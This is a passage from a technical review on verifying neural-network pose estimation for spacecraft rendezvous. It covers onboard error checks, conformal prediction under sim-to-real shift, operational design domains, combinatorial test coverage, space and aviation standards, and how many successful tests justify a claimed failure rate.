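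A transfer vehicle of the Italian company D-Orbit, launched in 2021, carried a flood-mapping network. The network's developers had also started from Sentinel-2 images, but then they downloaded a few pictures from the vehicle's own camera, retrained the network on the ground, sent up the new version and ran it on new images. This demonstrated the whole cycle of repair after launch. OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for testing software, also allowed software updates after launch, and *Development and Test of Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo based Pose Estimation* (2025) mentions that the satellite's SmartCam image classifier was back in use in a new deployment in 2023.

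The same paper mentions MoonNet, a network that flew on the first lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace. The lander crashed in April 2023 before its rover could take any pictures on the surface, so a flight doesn't always test the network on board.

A faulty cloud detector wastes some images, but people on the ground can spend weeks labeling pictures and training a replacement. A spacecraft approaching a dead satellite may have only hours of useful images, and a bad estimate can cause a collision. Park and D'Amico (2023) therefore proposed online training, in which the network learns during the approach.

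## Can the system tell in orbit when its estimate is wrong?

During the last metres of an approach, nobody on the ground has time to check each pose estimate before the spacecraft acts on it, so the spacecraft needs its own way to detect bad ones. The most dangerous errors are silent failures, wrong estimates that the system does not flag as unreliable.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

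The easiest warning sign to obtain is the network's own confidence, usually measured as the height of the brightest spot in each heatmap. Training penalises squared differences from the ideal heatmaps, so the best output for a given view is the average of the ideal heatmaps for all training images that look like it. If those images come equally often from two orientations, that average has two spots at half height, so a low peak indicates a real ambiguity in the view.

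This reasoning only covers images like those in the training set. If no rendered image contained a solar panel washed out by glare, training never penalised the network for putting a peak in the wrong place on such a panel. The network may then produce a tall, narrow peak far from the true keypoint. Cassinis and colleagues' filter diverged on testbed images because it relied on such peaks.

Confidence can still help identify flipped estimates. Church and Nikolian measured it by averaging the peak heights over all the keypoints in an image. For their single-pass networks, the median was between 0.88 and 0.92 on photographs where the estimated orientation was correct and between 0.31 and 0.41 where it was flipped. When they withheld the 2 per cent of estimates with the lowest confidence, the 303-million-parameter network's flip rate fell from 0.43 to 0.09 per cent on lightbox and from 0.47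 to 0.07 per cent on sunlamp. On lightbox, this removed 23 of 29 flips by withholding about 135 estimates. The 840-million-parameter network had no flips left after the same percentage was withheld.

But they chose these cuts after seeing the results. A spacecraft can't rank an image against thousands of later ones, so it needs a threshold fixed in advance. A threshold that removes 2 per cent of laboratory photographs might remove almost none of the images in orbit, or most of them.

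In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada consider raw confidence unsuitable for deciding whether to trust a pose, because it is not calibrated. This is compatible with Church and Nikolian's result, because a score can rank bad estimates below good ones without indicating how often an estimate with a given score is wrong.

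Some systems instead measure how much several copies of a network disagree. But the copies learn from the same rendered images, so they can make the same mistakes, as Church and Nikolian's copies did on one photograph in each SPEED+ set.

### Three checks and what they miss

Other checks compare the estimate with something besides the network's confidence. The table's entries are expectations based on how each check works, not measured detection rates.

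| Situation | Fit of the keypoints | Comparison with the filter | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare displaces one keypoint | Usually detected | Usually detected | Possibly detected |
| One mirrored pose among good ones | Often missed | Usually detected | Missed if the image looks ordinary |
| Mirrored pose from the first image onwards | Often missed | Missed | Missed if the images look ordinary |
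| Focal length has drifted slightly | Mostly missed | Missed | Missed |
| New but harmless background | No alarm | No alarm | Possible false alarm |

The first check uses the estimated pose to project the 3D keypoints into the image, then measures how far they are from the keypoints the network located. A single misplaced keypoint usually makes the fit poor. But the check misses any error that leaves the keypoints consistent with a wrong pose, such as the flips that can pass a similar check in self-training. If all the located keypoints are 5 pixels too far left, they fit a satellite slightly to the left of the true one.

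The second check is the navigation filter's rejection test, which also protects online training from bad keypoints. The test computes d², the squared difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction (the innovation), scaled by the expected covariance S. If the innovations follow a normal distribution with covariance S, d² for a keypoint, which has two coordinates, exceeds a threshold c with probability e^(−c/2). Park and D'Amico chose the threshold so that 99 per cent of good measurements pass, which gives c = 9.21. If the expected standard deviation is 3 pixels in every direction, the filter therefore rejects a keypoint more than 9.1 pixels from its predicted place. For a position or an orientation, which has three components, the threshold is 11.34.

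The result depends on S, which is hard to know before flight. For the pose that their network outputs directly, Park and D'Amico multiplied the error statistics from rendered images by 1,000 for use on testbed images. These statistics are squared errors, so the factor allows for errors about 32 times larger. The network's mean position error was only seven times larger on lightbox photographs (21.6 cm) than on rendered images (3.1 cm). The filter could therefore accept some estimates that a better-tuned test would reject, though too small a factor would have made it reject good ones.

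A mirrored pose that persists over many images is a more serious problem. If the network always adds the same half turn M to the true orientation R(t), it reports R(t)·M. Because M is constant, the mirrored satellite appears to turn at the same rate and about the same axis as the real one. If a filter starts from the mirrored pose, each new measurement will agree with the filter's prediction. Park and D'Amico start their filter from the network's estimate on the first image, so a flip in that image could matter much more than a later one.

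If the flips begin after the filter has settled on the correct orientation, the test should reject them at first. While the test rejects every measurement, the filter relies on its motion model alone and its uncertainty grows. This increases S and makes d² smaller, so a wrong pose that persists long enough may eventually pass. A constant offset may never trigger the test, because the filter settles around it.

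The third check looks for images unlike those in the training set. Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, used a method called SCOD, which estimates how well the training images determine the network's output on a new image. Training fixes some combinations of weights firmly and leaves others loose. SCOD summarises the looseness in a matrix Σ, calculated on the ground. For each new image, it calculates a second matrix F, which describes how sensitive the output is to each combination of weights. The uncertainty is approximately

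trace(F·Σ)

which is large when the output depends strongly on weights that training left loose.

One study trained a pose network on 300 simulated images of a satellite against black space. The test images also included some with lens flare or the Earth in the background, and up to 10 per cent of the pixels gradually failed. Labelling the images the network was most uncertain about and retraining on them improved it more, on average, than doing the same with random images. Choosing images for variety as well as uncertainty worked about as well as labelling every image, with half the labels.

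This suggests that SCOD finds images worth learning from, but it is only indirect evidence that SCOD would make a good alarm. Banerjee and colleagues measured the benefit of retraining, not how many bad estimates SCOD detected or how many good ones it wrongly flagged. All of their images were simulated. An unfamiliar image also may not cause an error, and an ordinary-looking one can still produce a flip.

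The check also takes computing time, because finding F requires a backward pass through the network, like the one used in training. On a small graphics computer, Park and D'Amico measured 24 milliseconds for an ordinary pass through a small pose network and 242 milliseconds for a training step. A training step includes other work too, so the second figure is only a rough guide to how long the check would take.

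### Conformal prediction

Unlike these checks, conformal prediction turns a trained network's output into a set of poses that contains the true pose with a chosen probability, provided one important condition holds. The network needs no retraining, and its errors don't have to follow a normal distribution.

Chenni and colleagues use a version that Heng Yang and Marco Pavone developed in 2023 for keypoint networks:

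1. Run the network on n labelled calibration images that it did not train on. For each keypoint k, read off the most likely location qₖ and its probability pₖ, after scaling the heatmap so that all its pixels add up to 1.
2. Give each image a score, the largest value of pₖ·‖yₖ − qₖ‖ among its keypoints, where yₖ is the true location. The score is high when a keypoint is far from its true place and the network gave the wrong location a high probability.
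3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold τ.
4. On a new image, draw a disk of radius τ/pₖ around each located keypoint.
5. Output every pose that places all the keypoints inside their disks.

With 1,000 calibration images and 10 per cent allowed misses, the position is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so τ is the 901st smallest score. If τ is 0.5 pixels, a keypoint with a probability of 0.05 gets a disk of radius 10 pixels, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a disk of radius 50 pixels.

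The proof uses only the rank of the new image's score among the calibration scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. It is no higher than τ in 901 of them, a probability of 901/1,001, or just over 90 per cent. Setting τ at the 900th score would give 89.9 per cent, just short of the target. Whenever the new score is no higher than τ, every true keypoint lies inside its disk, so the true pose is in the set.

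Sometimes no pose fits all the disks and the set is empty. An empty set can't contain the true pose, so it serves as an alarm. A large set is also a warning, because very different poses remain possible.

The 90 per cent is an average over all conditions. If the sets contained the true pose in 98 per cent of easy images and 58 per cent of difficult ones, and a fifth of the images were difficult, the average would still be 90 per cent. But while a spacecraft spent ten minutes in difficult lighting, its sets would contain the true pose in only about 58 per cent of images.

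### Why calibration on rendered images fails

The rank argument requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probability of the whole collection. Random draws from one source are exchangeable, but rendered images and a photograph are not, because the network makes larger errors on photographs. A photograph's score is therefore more likely to rank near the top, above a threshold calculated from rendered images.

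Chenni and colleagues measured the effect on all 9,531 SPEED+ photographs, using a network trained only on rendered images. They first calibrated on rendered images from the validation set. They then used CycleGAN to make those images look like photographs and recalculated the threshold. Other teams had used image translation to train networks, but Chenni and colleagues used it only to set the threshold. In the table, a silent failure is a non-empty set that excludes the true pose.

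| Target | Photographs | Calibration images | True pose in set | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | Rendered | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Lightbox | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | Rendered | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 70% | Lightbox | Rendered | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Lightbox | Translated | 92.1% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
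| 70% | Sunlamp | Rendered | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | Translated | 87.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% |

Calibration on rendered images broke the guarantee at both targets. At a target of 95 per cent, however, the sets contained the true pose in 96.6 per cent of lightbox and 96.8 per cent of sunlamp photographs. A few rendered images with very high scores had set that threshold, and most photographs scored below it. A developer who tested only the 95 per cent target would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee holds on real images.

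Translation worked much better, and DUNIT, a second translation model, gave almost the same results. But the actual share no longer matched the stated target. Lowering the target from 90 to 70 per cent reduced the actual share on lightbox by only 1.5 percentage points. With a target of 95 per cent, the shares with CycleGAN were slightly too low, at 94.5 per cent on lightbox and 93.7 per cent on sunlamp.

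An inequality limits how much can go wrong:

share of sets containing the true pose ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

P is the distribution of scores on calibration images, and Q is the distribution of scores on real images. The total-variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The inequality follows because "the score is at most τ" is one such event. It depends only on the scores, so translated images don't have to look perfectly real as long as the network makes similar errors on them.

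Without translation, only 10.6 per cent of the sunlamp sets contained the true pose at a target of 80 per cent, which puts the distance at roughly 0.69 or more. At the 90 per cent target, the minimum share that the inequality guarantees is then no higher than 21 per cent, although the measured share was 66 per cent. The inequality explains the loss but doesn't help a mission team predict it, because measuring the distance requires labelled real images.

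### What the pose sets are worth

Chenni and colleagues report in summary that silent failures fell from up to 43.5 per cent to at most 3.3 per cent. The 43.5 per cent figure comes from the 70 per cent target, which few missions would choose for a safety check. At the 90 per cent target, silent failures fell from 8.0 to 2.9 per cent on lightbox and from 18.1 to 2.9 per cent on sunlamp.

Many of these silent failures may also have been small errors. At the 70 per cent target, the disks in two example photographs had a median radius below 4 pixels, so a slightly misplaced keypoint could exclude the true pose. The method's single pose estimate, which averages samples from the set, was still fairly accurate, with a mean pose error of 0.081 on lightbox. The 43.5 per cent therefore can't be read as a flip rate.

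The opposite problem is that a set can contain the true pose because it contains so many poses. At the 90 per cent target, the disks for the two example photographs had a median radius of 86 to 111 pixels with translated calibration and about 11 with rendered calibration. The median position error of the averaged pose rose from 2.6 to 11.8 cm on lightbox and from 4.2 to 11.8 cm on sunlamp. A spacecraft could tolerate this error while inspecting the target from 10 m, but perhaps not while reaching for a fitting. Chenni and colleagues suggest a lower target than 90 per cent, because errors were smaller at 70 per cent and the sets still contained the true pose far more often than required.

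The researchers also describe their test as favourable, because the translation models learned from unlabelled photographs from the same sets used for testing, whereas a mission might have only photographs from a ground laboratory. All the photographs show a mockup, and the researchers tested only one pose network, so the results don't guarantee the same performance with another target, light source or translation model. Images from an approach are also a problem, because neighbouring images are closely related and a run of them isn't exchangeable with randomly chosen calibration images.

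### What the spacecraft does after an alarm

The mildest response is to rely on the filter's motion model alone, as Park and D'Amico's filter does when it rejects every measurement in an image. This works for a short time. Over 30 seconds, an error of 1 cm/s in the estimated closing speed adds 30 cm of position error, and an error of 0.1 degrees per second in the target's estimated rotation rate adds 3 degrees of orientation error.

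The spacecraft can also stop approaching and hold its distance while it takes more images, but this can prolong a bad view. In the SHIRT sequences, the network did much worse during the hold than during the approach, which Park and D'Amico attribute partly to the limited range of views. Retreating to a safe orbit around the target provides new views and more time but uses fuel. Planning the retreat requires a reasonable estimate of the target's position, though not necessarily of its orientation.

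A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) describes a system that combines an ordinary camera with an event camera. The system's uncertainty estimate rose during harsh light and slow motion, and it tracked the size of the error well even in sequences where the pose estimates were poor. The researchers suggest that a spacecraft could use this estimate to warn operators on the ground. In one close view, however, both cameras' results suffered, possibly because of the sim-to-real gap. A second sensor is a weaker safeguard if both sensors' networks were trained on unrealistic simulations.

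These responses work only if they start early enough. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* recommends keeping enough distance from the target to allow for pose error, motion during sensing and computing, control error and braking. For example, suppose a spacecraft approaches at 5 cm/s and can slow down by 1 mm/s². Braking takes 0.05²/(2 × 0.001) = 1.25 m. With 15 cm for pose error, 10 cm for control error and 10 cm for motion during a two-second delay, the total is 1.6 m. Waiting ten more seconds to confirm an alarm adds another 50 cm.

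A backup controller can enforce such a limit automatically. The same review describes a ground experiment in which a backup controller kept a target in the camera's line of sight. This was guaranteed only if disturbances stayed within a known bound, which a filter's uncertainty estimate doesn't provide. If the filter's estimated uncertainty is low but its pose estimate is mirrored, the backup controller may act too late or in the wrong direction.

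### Why the alarm needs its own tests

An error check developed on simulated images can have its own sim-to-real gap. The separate error-checking network for Cygnus removed most of the bad estimates from rendered images but few of the flips from photographs taken in orbit. Good pose accuracy in a test campaign is therefore weak evidence that the error check works.

False alarms need testing too. With one image every two seconds, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent means about 36 false alarms an hour. A spacecraft that retreated each time would probably never reach its target. Requiring five alarms in a row would stop most isolated false alarms from triggering a retreat, but it would also delay the response to a real fault by several seconds, so the spacecraft would need more distance from the target. It would help less when false alarms come in runs, for example while a harmless new background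 remains in view.

An accurate network makes the alarm harder to test because it produces few natural failures. Church and Nikolian's best configuration failed on only 13 photographs, too few to measure how often an alarm would miss a failure. Engineers can create more failures by blocking part of the view, overexposing the camera or replacing correct poses with mirrored ones, sometimes in long runs that begin with the first image. They should also let the spacecraft respond in a closed-loop test, because holding position or retreating changes the images that follow.

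In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) propose protecting spacecraft in flight with a watchdog, which monitors the inside of a neural network for signs that its performance will get worse, and a separate guardrail, which enforces hard safety limits. Their case study is a network that controls a spacecraft's orientation, and they leave methods for verifying perception to future work. They also recommend introducing sensor and actuator faults during hardware tests, but had not yet done so.

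## Which conditions must the tests cover?

Tests must cover light, distance and the state of the target as well as faults, because all of these affect the network. Engineers need a written list of the conditions, called the operational domain or operational design domain, before they can judge whether they have tested enough. The idea came from the car industry, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023).

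ESA, national space agencies and European industry agree on common standards through a body called ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends defining the domain with ranges for measurable quantities and lists of allowed values for everything else.

### One approach, written out

Suppose a spacecraft in low Earth orbit approaches a dead satellite about 1 m long, closing from 20 m to 2 m away. Its operational domain might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

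| Factor | Inside the domain | How the spacecraft can check |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 to 20 m | Laser rangefinder |
| Relative orientation | Any | Only from its own pose estimates |
| Sun direction | At least 40 degrees from the camera's viewing direction; no eclipse | Sun sensor and orbit data |
| Earth in view | None, part of the frame or all of it | Its own orientation and orbit data |
| Exposure | Half to double the best exposure time | Camera settings and brightness of the image |
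| Spin rate of the target | 0 to 2 degrees per second | Only from its own pose estimates |
| Target condition | Foil at 50 to 100 per cent of its original brightness; antennas bent by up to 10 degrees | Inspection images, which people on the ground review |
| Camera faults | Focal length within 0.1 per cent; up to 0.1 per cent of pixels permanently bright | Pictures of stars and of dark sky |
| Processor state | Normal or low-power mode; estimates at most 2 seconds old | Onboard clock |

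The last column matters because a limit protects the spacecraft only if something can detect when the spacecraft crosses it. The spacecraft can measure the Sun's direction independently, but it knows the target's orientation only from the network under test. If the domain excluded views of the target's back, a flipped estimate could prevent the spacecraft from detecting that it was viewing the back. Including all orientations in the domain requires more tests but avoids this problem.

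The mission has to avoid conditions outside the domain. At 5 cm/s, the 18 m approach takes six minutes, so it fits easily into the sunlit part of an orbit. But if an alarm makes the spacecraft stop, the target could enter eclipse while it waits, and a retreat could take the spacecraft beyond 20 m. Engineers therefore also have to test what the spacecraft does outside the domain. ECSS recommends such tests with unfamiliar inputs, partly to see whether the backup systems respond correctly.

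### Turning "harsh lighting" into a requirement

"The system works under harsh lighting" can't fail a test, because it doesn't define harsh lighting or what counts as working. A testable version could read:

> The target is 2 to 10 m away in direct sunlight, and 5 to 30 per cent of its pixels are saturated. In every test approach, the complete pipeline provides a pose without an alarm for at least 90 per cent of images. If the orientation error exceeds 5 degrees or the position error exceeds 2 per cent of the range, an alarm follows within 4 seconds.

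Testers can measure the share of saturated pixels in each image, so two laboratories can agree on whether an image belongs in the test. "Complete pipeline" means that testers can't supply perfect crops around the target. Without the 90 per cent rule, a system that always raised an alarm would pass. The 4 seconds come from the distance available for braking, since a spacecraft moving at 5 cm/s travels 20 cm in that time.

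When more than 30 per cent of the target's pixels are saturated, the correct response may be an alarm instead of a pose. Testers should therefore keep images like those removed from SPEED+.

### Errors broken down by condition

Few studies report pose error separately for each condition. Gallet, Marabotto and Chambon come closest in *Exploring AI-Based Satellite Pose Estimation*. They rendered 120,000 images of the Earth-observation satellite Sentinel-3 and trained SPNv2, the network with separate outputs for keypoints and pose, on 64,000 of them. They tested it on 20,000 images under nominal conditions and 20,000 under perturbed ones.

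In the perturbed set, the exposure time varied from half to double the best value, and the satellite's materials reflected as little as half the normal amount of light. The foil had one of five wrinkle patterns instead of always the same one. The lens blur also varied, and the differences in sensitivity between pixels were twice as large.

The table gives their results for cropped images. Each error figure is the radius of a region meant to contain 90 per cent of the errors. An outlier is an error outside the region that would contain 99 per cent of the errors if they were normally distributed.

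| Network output | Conditions | Rotation (degrees) | Position (m) | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints, then PnP | Nominal | 7 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Keypoints, then PnP | Perturbed | 10 | 2.1 | 30% |
| Direct pose | Nominal | 14 | 2.2 | 15% |
| Direct pose | Perturbed | 16 | 3.0 | 17% |

The perturbations increased the keypoint pipeline's position error by 75 per cent but left its share of outliers unchanged. Dangerous errors may still have become more common, because Gallet and colleagues appear to have fitted the outlier limit to each set's own errors, which would have raised the limit as the errors grew. A fixed limit, such as 30 degrees for a flip, would show whether this happened.

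All five perturbations changed together, so the averages don't show which one degraded performance. Each test image has its own exposure and material brightness, so grouping the images by exposure and comparing their errors could help identify the cause. ECSS recommends this kind of test, called slicing, for parts of the domain that are especially critical or difficult, such as the darkest images.

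Gallet and colleagues separated the errors by range and found that they grew roughly with the square of the distance. For distance errors, this follows from the camera equations. With the SPEED+ camera, a one-pixel mistake causes a distance error of 3.3 cm at 10 m and about 13 cm at 20 m. An average over the whole approach could therefore hide both poor accuracy at long range and good accuracy at close range.

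These results come entirely from rendered images, which Gallet and colleagues chose partly because sunlight is hard to reproduce on the ground. They still call testing on a robotic testbed mandatory.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose a team wants at least one image for every combination of viewpoint, Sun direction and range, with angles divided into steps of about 10 degrees. A full sphere covers 41,253 square degrees, which gives about 413 cells of 10 by 10 degrees for the direction from which the camera sees the target. The camera can also roll around its viewing direction, which adds 36 steps. That makes about 15,000 cells for relative orientation. The Sun's direction needs another 410 or so, and the range can have ten bands:

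15,000 × 410 × 10 ≈ 61 million cells

Even if each of the 9,531 testbed images in SPEED+ fell into a different cell, they would cover only about one cell in 6,400. A laboratory taking one photograph every 10 seconds without stopping would need more than 19 years to cover every cell.

Rendering is much faster. Legrand and colleagues' radiance fields generated about 3 million images in three days, and at that rate 61 million would take two months. But those images would test the network only under simulated sunlight and on simulated foil. They would also leave out most of the domain. Covering three exposure levels, two backgrounds, three spin rates and four target conditions would take 72 times as many images, or more than 4 billion.

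One image per cell wouldn't be enough either, because glare from a polished panel can appear and disappear within a single cell. Smaller cells would reduce this problem, but halving the angular steps multiplies the number of cells by 32, because five of the six dimensions are angles.

### Restricting the approach

A mission can reduce the number of test cells by flying only in conditions it has tested. Suppose the camera stays within 20 degrees of the target's docking axis, its roll stays within 10 degrees of a planned value, and the Sun stays within 60 degrees of the same axis. That leaves about 12 viewing directions, 2 roll steps and 103 Sun directions. Ten range bands bring the total to about 25,000 cells, which a laboratory could cover in a few days at the same rate.

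This works well for a satellite that holds its orientation, but a tumbling one turns its other sides towards the camera. To stay in front of the same side, the spacecraft would have to circle the turning target, unless that side lies on the spin axis. For a target that turns at 1 degree per second, circling at 10 m requires a constant acceleration of about 3 mm/s². A spacecraft limited to 1 mm/s² would have to stay within about 3.3 m of the target.

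The restriction also has to hold when something goes wrong. If the spacecraft uses the network's pose estimate to stay in the corridor, an undetected error in that estimate can expose the network to views that nobody tested.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Combinatorial testing requires every pair, or every triple, of factor values to appear together in at least one test, rather than covering every combination of all the factors. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST provided the main evidence for this approach in 2004. In the conventional software they studied, one or two factors were enough to trigger most failures, and no failure needed more than six.

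Take four factors with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. These nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Range | Sunlight from | Background | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | Behind the camera | Black | Half |
| 2 | 3 m | An oblique angle | Edge of the Earth | Best |
| 3 | 3 m | The side | Earth only | Double |
| 4 | 8 m | Behind the camera | Edge of the Earth | Double |
| 5 | 8 m | An oblique angle | Earth only | Half |
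| 6 | 8 m | The side | Black | Best |
| 7 | 15 m | Behind the camera | Earth only | Best |
| 8 | 15 m | An oblique angle | Black | Double |
| 9 | 15 m | The side | Edge of the Earth | Half |

Sunlight from the side, for example, appears once with each range, each background and each exposure. But the nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. If the network fails only at 8 m with light from the side and double exposure, these nine tests miss the failure. Covering every triple takes 27 tests.

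Some pairs of conditions are physically impossible. For example, if the Sun were almost directly behind the target while the Earth filled the view, the Earth would block the sunlight. Testers have to remove tests that include such pairs and then check that the remaining tests still cover every possible pair.

Only nine tests are needed because the values are coarse. A bright reflection depends on both the viewing direction and the Sun's direction. In steps of 10 degrees, each has about 413 values, which gives roughly 170,000 pairs. Rendering that many images is feasible, but it is about 18 times the number of testbed images in SPEED+. Two images taken under the same test condition can also differ in ways that affect the network's output, such as the wrinkles in the foil.

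### Sampling the mission and searching for failures

Pairwise tests include rare conditions as often as common ones. To estimate how often the system will fail in flight, a team has to account for how often each condition will occur. It can do this by simulating many approaches with different dates, starting points and spin rates, then drawing test images from them.

The team can also test a rare condition more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the low light just before eclipse makes up 1 per cent of the mission's images but half of the test images. If the network fails on 10 per cent of these and 0.2 per cent of the others, the expected failure rate in flight is

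0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%

even though 5.1 per cent of the test images failed. If low light turned out to make up 5 per cent of the mission's images, the rate would be about 0.7 per cent. ECSS warns of this problem. Even when every input stays within the tested range, performance can fall because difficult inputs become more frequent.

Searching for failures is a better way to find out what makes the network fail. ECSS mentions subset simulation, which approaches rare failures in stages:

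1. Test 1,000 random scenes and find the error that the worst tenth exceed, for example 3 degrees.
2. Make small changes to those 100 scenes, such as moving the Sun slightly. Keep only changes that leave the error above 3 degrees, until there are again 1,000 scenes. Suppose the worst tenth of these exceed 10 degrees.
3. Repeat the process from the new worst tenth. Suppose a tenth of the resulting scenes exceed 30 degrees.

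If the random changes follow the rules that keep the sampling fair, the estimated chance of an error above 30 degrees is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. The search found about 100 flips in about 3,000 scenes, although many of these flips will resemble one another. The same number of purely random scenes would contain about three flips.

Flips are hard to find with this method because the error in a nearly symmetric satellite's estimated orientation can jump from 2 degrees to 180 after a tiny change in the scene, with no gradual increase to guide the search. The search could instead use a signal that changes earlier, such as the height of a second peak in the heatmaps.

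The search finds scenes where the network fails in the simulator. Some of these failures may be rendering artefacts, so engineers should recreate the worst scenes in a laboratory. Finding no failures would be weak evidence of safety, because the search may have started in the wrong places.

### Coverage inside the network

Another approach measures coverage by activity inside the network instead of by conditions in the scene. ECSS describes a test method called DeepXplore, for networks whose units output either zero or a positive number. A set of test images achieves full coverage if every unit gives a positive output for at least one image. If a unit outputs zero for every image, the tests have left some of the network's behaviour unexamined.

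Full coverage is a weak result, though, because it requires only that each unit be active in at least one test. A network with 1,000 such units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. A unit that responds to a solar panel's edge may be active both in a clear image and in one where glare has moved the apparent edge. The second image adds no coverage, but it is more likely to produce a wrong pose.

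A developer could instead group rendered images by similarity in the network's internal features and check which groups the testbed images fall into. This accounts for combinations of units, but it works only if the network's features distinguish the images. If a washed-out panel and an ordinary one produce similar features, both images will fall into the same group and the check will miss the gap in coverage.

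These measures are more useful for generating tests. According to ECSS, TensorFuzz and DeepEvolution, two tools that search for inputs causing new activity in a network, can find images on which the network and its rounded version disagree. This would help a team that converts a network to 8-bit numbers for flight.

### What the standards require

Rules for software and for spacecraft approaches can be binding, but they don't specify how many of these conditions a team must test. The general ECSS software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 (ECSS, 2025), covers verification and validation, but it applies only as far as a project adopts it. ECSS acknowledges in the handbook that its software quality requirements suit predictable control algorithms, not learning systems.

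Under NASA's 2022 software requirements, NPR 7150.2D, tests of safety-critical software must cover 100 per cent of the decisions in its code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. But most of a network's behaviour comes from its weights, and the network runs nearly the same code for every image. A few easy images could therefore satisfy much of this requirement without testing the network in glare.

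Spacecraft that visit the International Space Station must also follow binding approach rules. They need permission to enter the zones around it, which include a sphere with a radius of 200 m, as ESA's ATV cargo craft did. These rules restrict a visitor's path but don't specify how varied the images used to test its software must be, and they don't cover approaches to a dead satellite elsewhere. The international standard ISO 24330 (2022) gives general principles for rendezvous and servicing, which are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

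The most specific advice for space is in the ECSS handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. ECSS's *Space engineering* catalogue still listed the issue of 15 November 2024 in August 2026. The handbook recommends defining a domain and including worst cases and corner cases in the data. It also describes slicing, statistical sampling and coverage inside the network, but its guidance on these subjects sets no minimum coverage. It suggests an F1 score above 0.9 as a rule of thumb for classifiers. This score combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, so it measures performance on the test data, not how much of the domain the data cover.

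The handbook excludes the most critical software, category A. This includes software for functions whose failure could be catastrophic when nothing else can compensate. The same software can fall into category B, which the handbook covers, if there is a suitable independent backup. Whether the handbook applies to a rendezvous network may therefore depend on the rest of the spacecraft. The handbook also excludes training in orbit, because ECSS considered it unlikely to be used in the near future.

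More specific requirements may follow. ECSS (2025) lists a planned standard on verifying and validating machine learning, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C. ESA is also funding a project by KP Labs and Airbus that is meant to help extend the handbook and includes vision-based navigation as a test case.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects evidence that a machine-learning system works within its declared domain. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Aviation rules don't apply to spacecraft, but they offer a comparison. EASA published Issue 2 of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, according to EASA (2026). It also proposed detailed specifications in November 2025.

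EASA's summary gives no numerical threshold for this coverage. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* acknowledges that more research is needed to find practicable ways to comply. Before testing starts, developers also have to use the domain as a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing their data, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

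A coverage percentage would mean little without a rule for cell size. With steps of 30 degrees for the viewing and Sun directions, three range bands and no separate cells for roll, the number of cells falls from 61 million to about 6,300. A set of 9,531 photographs could then nominally cover the whole domain. A mission team and its customer therefore need to agree on the cells before testing starts, and base their size on how quickly the network's errors change with angle and distance.

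## How many successful tests justify trust?

Once a mission team knows which conditions to cover, it has to decide how many tests to run. Suppose it accepts a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses n so that a system at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing this:

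(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,  so  n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

A team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure probability is below a limit p if the system passes roughly 3/p tests without a failure. That means 299 tests for a limit of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. A system that is only just unacceptable would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The probability that the tested system is unacceptable is a different figure, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the tests.

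A good system can also fail such a campaign. If its true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests.

### When some tests fail

If k of n tests fail, the upper limit on p is the value at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

Σ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,  summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. Church and Nikolian's best configuration flipped the target in about seven of 6,740 lightbox images, a rate of 0.10 per cent. The equation gives an upper limit of 0.195 per cent, nearly twice the observed rate. For sunlamp, about six flips in 2,791 images give a limit of 0.42 per cent.

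Each failure increases the number of tests required. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests with one failure, 6,290 with two and 13,150 with seven. If the developers repair the network after a failure, they can't simply count the earlier successes, because those tests were run on a different network.

The limit for the lightbox images also needs correcting because Church and Nikolian compared settings on the test images. Their main results cover 16 configurations. For a limit to hold for all 16 at once, the 5 per cent threshold must be divided by 16, which raises the lightbox limit to about 0.27 per cent. This still doesn't account for any settings they tried but didn't report.

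### Why images are not independent tests

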